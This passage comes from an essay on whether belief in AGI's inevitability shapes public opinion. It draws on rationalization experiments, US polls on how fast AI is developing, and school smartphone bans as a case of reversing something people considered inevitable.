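Belief in inevitability could also affect the public, either by making people like what they expect or by convincing them that resistance is pointless. Psychologists have mostly studied the first effect.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people in California in the week before the 2000 presidential election. Each person read one of five made-up expert forecasts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's victory would be on a scale from 1 to 9. Republicans rated either candidate's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely. Democrats rated a Gore victory as less desirable when it seemed less likely.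 They also rated a Bush victory as slightly more desirable when it seemed more likely, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. People who supported neither party showed no clear change.

An election forecast also tells people which candidate is popular, so Kay and colleagues ran a second study that avoided this problem. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. The more likely a very large increase seemed, the less the students minded it, although they still disliked it. They didn't adjust their views of small changes, presumably because they had less reason to care.

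In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons found that people can also react in the opposite way. They told some students that a lower speed limit in cities would definitely take effect, and others that it probably would, but officials still had to vote. The first group viewed lower limits more favourably than students who had read about no new law, and the second group viewed them less favourably. The effect came from students who drove often. In a second study, Americans resisted a ban on using mobile phones while driving if it would apply to them, even when it had only a small chance of failing.

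These results seem to conflict, because an 80 per cent chance of higher fees softened students' opposition, while a very likely ban hardened opposition to it. Perhaps people resist when they can see how someone might still stop a change, as they could when a vote hadn't yet taken place. If so, people might oppose AGI less if told that it is certain, and more if told that it is very likely but that a treaty could prevent it. But AGI is a much stranger prospect than a speed limit, and the samples were small (76 people in the speed limit study).

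Kristin Laurin later studied real changes in three field studies. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she reports that people's views improved once an expected change had actually happened. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the numbers:

| Change | People surveyed | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles | 29 before, 50 after | The second group viewed the ban more favourably |
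| Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on patios | 127 smokers before, 121 after | The second group played down how much they had smoked there |
| Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 | 621 people, three times each | Nearly twice as many became more positive as became more negative |

The bottle study was tiny, and different people answered before and after. The inauguration study is the most convincing of the three, because Laurin followed the same people and registered her analysis plan in advance. Even people who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration tended to become more positive. Laurin concludes that polls taken before a change overestimate how much opposition will remain after it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

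Some related findings have failed to replicate. *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records that in a 2026 study in Japan, Kakimoto and colleagues failed to reproduce a 2005 study by Kay on how people defend the society they live in. A large group of laboratories also failed to reproduce a standard experiment on cognitive dissonance, one of the theories behind the election study, though Sleegers et al. (2024) caution in *When replication fails* that this result doesn't refute the theory. Neither project repeated the election study or Laurin's field studies, but together they are a reason not to rely heavily on either.

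Public opinion of AI does not fit well with the idea that people come to like whatever seems settled. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34 per cent to just over 50 per cent in three years. Over that time, AI became part of daily life and its makers kept saying that it was here to stay.

No published experiment seems to have compared the views or behavior of people told that AGI is certain with those of people told that it is avoidable. In the nearest one, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts of transformative AI ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets.

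*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI had already predicted what each participant would do. Participants could still choose the option that paid more, but some let the prediction influence their choice, even though they knew nothing about the AI's accuracy. This shows that a prediction can affect the behaviour it is about, at least in a laboratory game, but the experiments didn't test beliefs about whether AGI will arrive.

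### What Americans want

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64 per cent held this view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63 per cent thought it was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent thought it was advancing too fast.

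Fewer people want to stop AI development altogether. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, is that Americans want to slow it but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), however, found that most of 2,000 adults opposed developing human-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, and it asked about a condition that few people would reject.

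Voters find the argument about China less persuasive than officials do. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The choice was rather artificial, since someone could want to be careful and still stay ahead. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority, while about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be.

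These answers show what people want, but not whether they think anyone can slow AI down. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* concludes from several polls that the public sees AI's expansion as "all but inevitable". Expecting more AI products is a much weaker belief than thinking no government could prevent AGI. Pollsters could easily ask about the stronger belief. If most people want slower progress but think it impossible, politicians will feel less pressure to act than the headline figures suggest.

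### When a forecast provokes opposition

Merton also described the reverse of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a forecast and so prevent it from coming true. Warnings about AGI have sometimes worked this way. Fisher and Severini recount that António Guterres cited the 2023 statement on extinction risk within two weeks of its release, when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries can cooperate more easily as people come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful, though it accepts that public concern doesn't necessarily change policy.

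Expecting AGI has led people to act in opposite ways. Altman started a company, while others joined a protest. How people respond depends largely on whether they hear that AGI is coming *unless* someone stops it or that it is coming *whatever* anyone does, because only the second version implies that protest is useless.

Telling people that AGI is avoidable is also risky. Dafoe warned about naive ideas of what people can change. Someone who is sure that governments will step in may neglect safety research or put off preparing for job losses. If governments don't, that person could lose the time they most needed. A forecaster who thinks AGI is very likely should say so, even at the risk of encouraging investors, and should also say what might prevent it.

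### Smartphones in schools

In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) gives smartphones as a recent example of people changing their minds about something they had considered inevitable. For about 15 years, he writes, Americans treated smartphones and social media as a fact of life. Then evidence of harm to teenagers' mental health began to appear, and school districts started to ban phones.

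Many schools had banned phones before and later dropped the bans. According to federal figures, about 91 per cent of American public schools prohibited non-academic phone use in 2009–10, but only 66 per cent did six years later. New York City lifted its ban in 2015. Florida then restricted phones in class by law in 2023, and more than half the states had adopted some restriction by the end of 2025. New York State now bans phones for the whole school day.

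Some AI developers say they are racing to build something they would prefer nobody to have. Many college students were in a similar position with TikTok, according to a study by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, who asked more than 1,000 American students about leaving the app for four weeks. On average, the students wanted about $59 to leave while everyone else stayed, but would have paid about $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave together.

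The reversal is only partial, since teenagers still have smartphones and use them after school. A school that bans phones also doesn't fall behind schools that allow them, whereas an AI company that stops might fall behind its rivals. The case counts against inevitability in Kevin Kelly's strong sense, that a technology will spread whatever people choose, but it has little bearing on whether somebody will build the first AGI.
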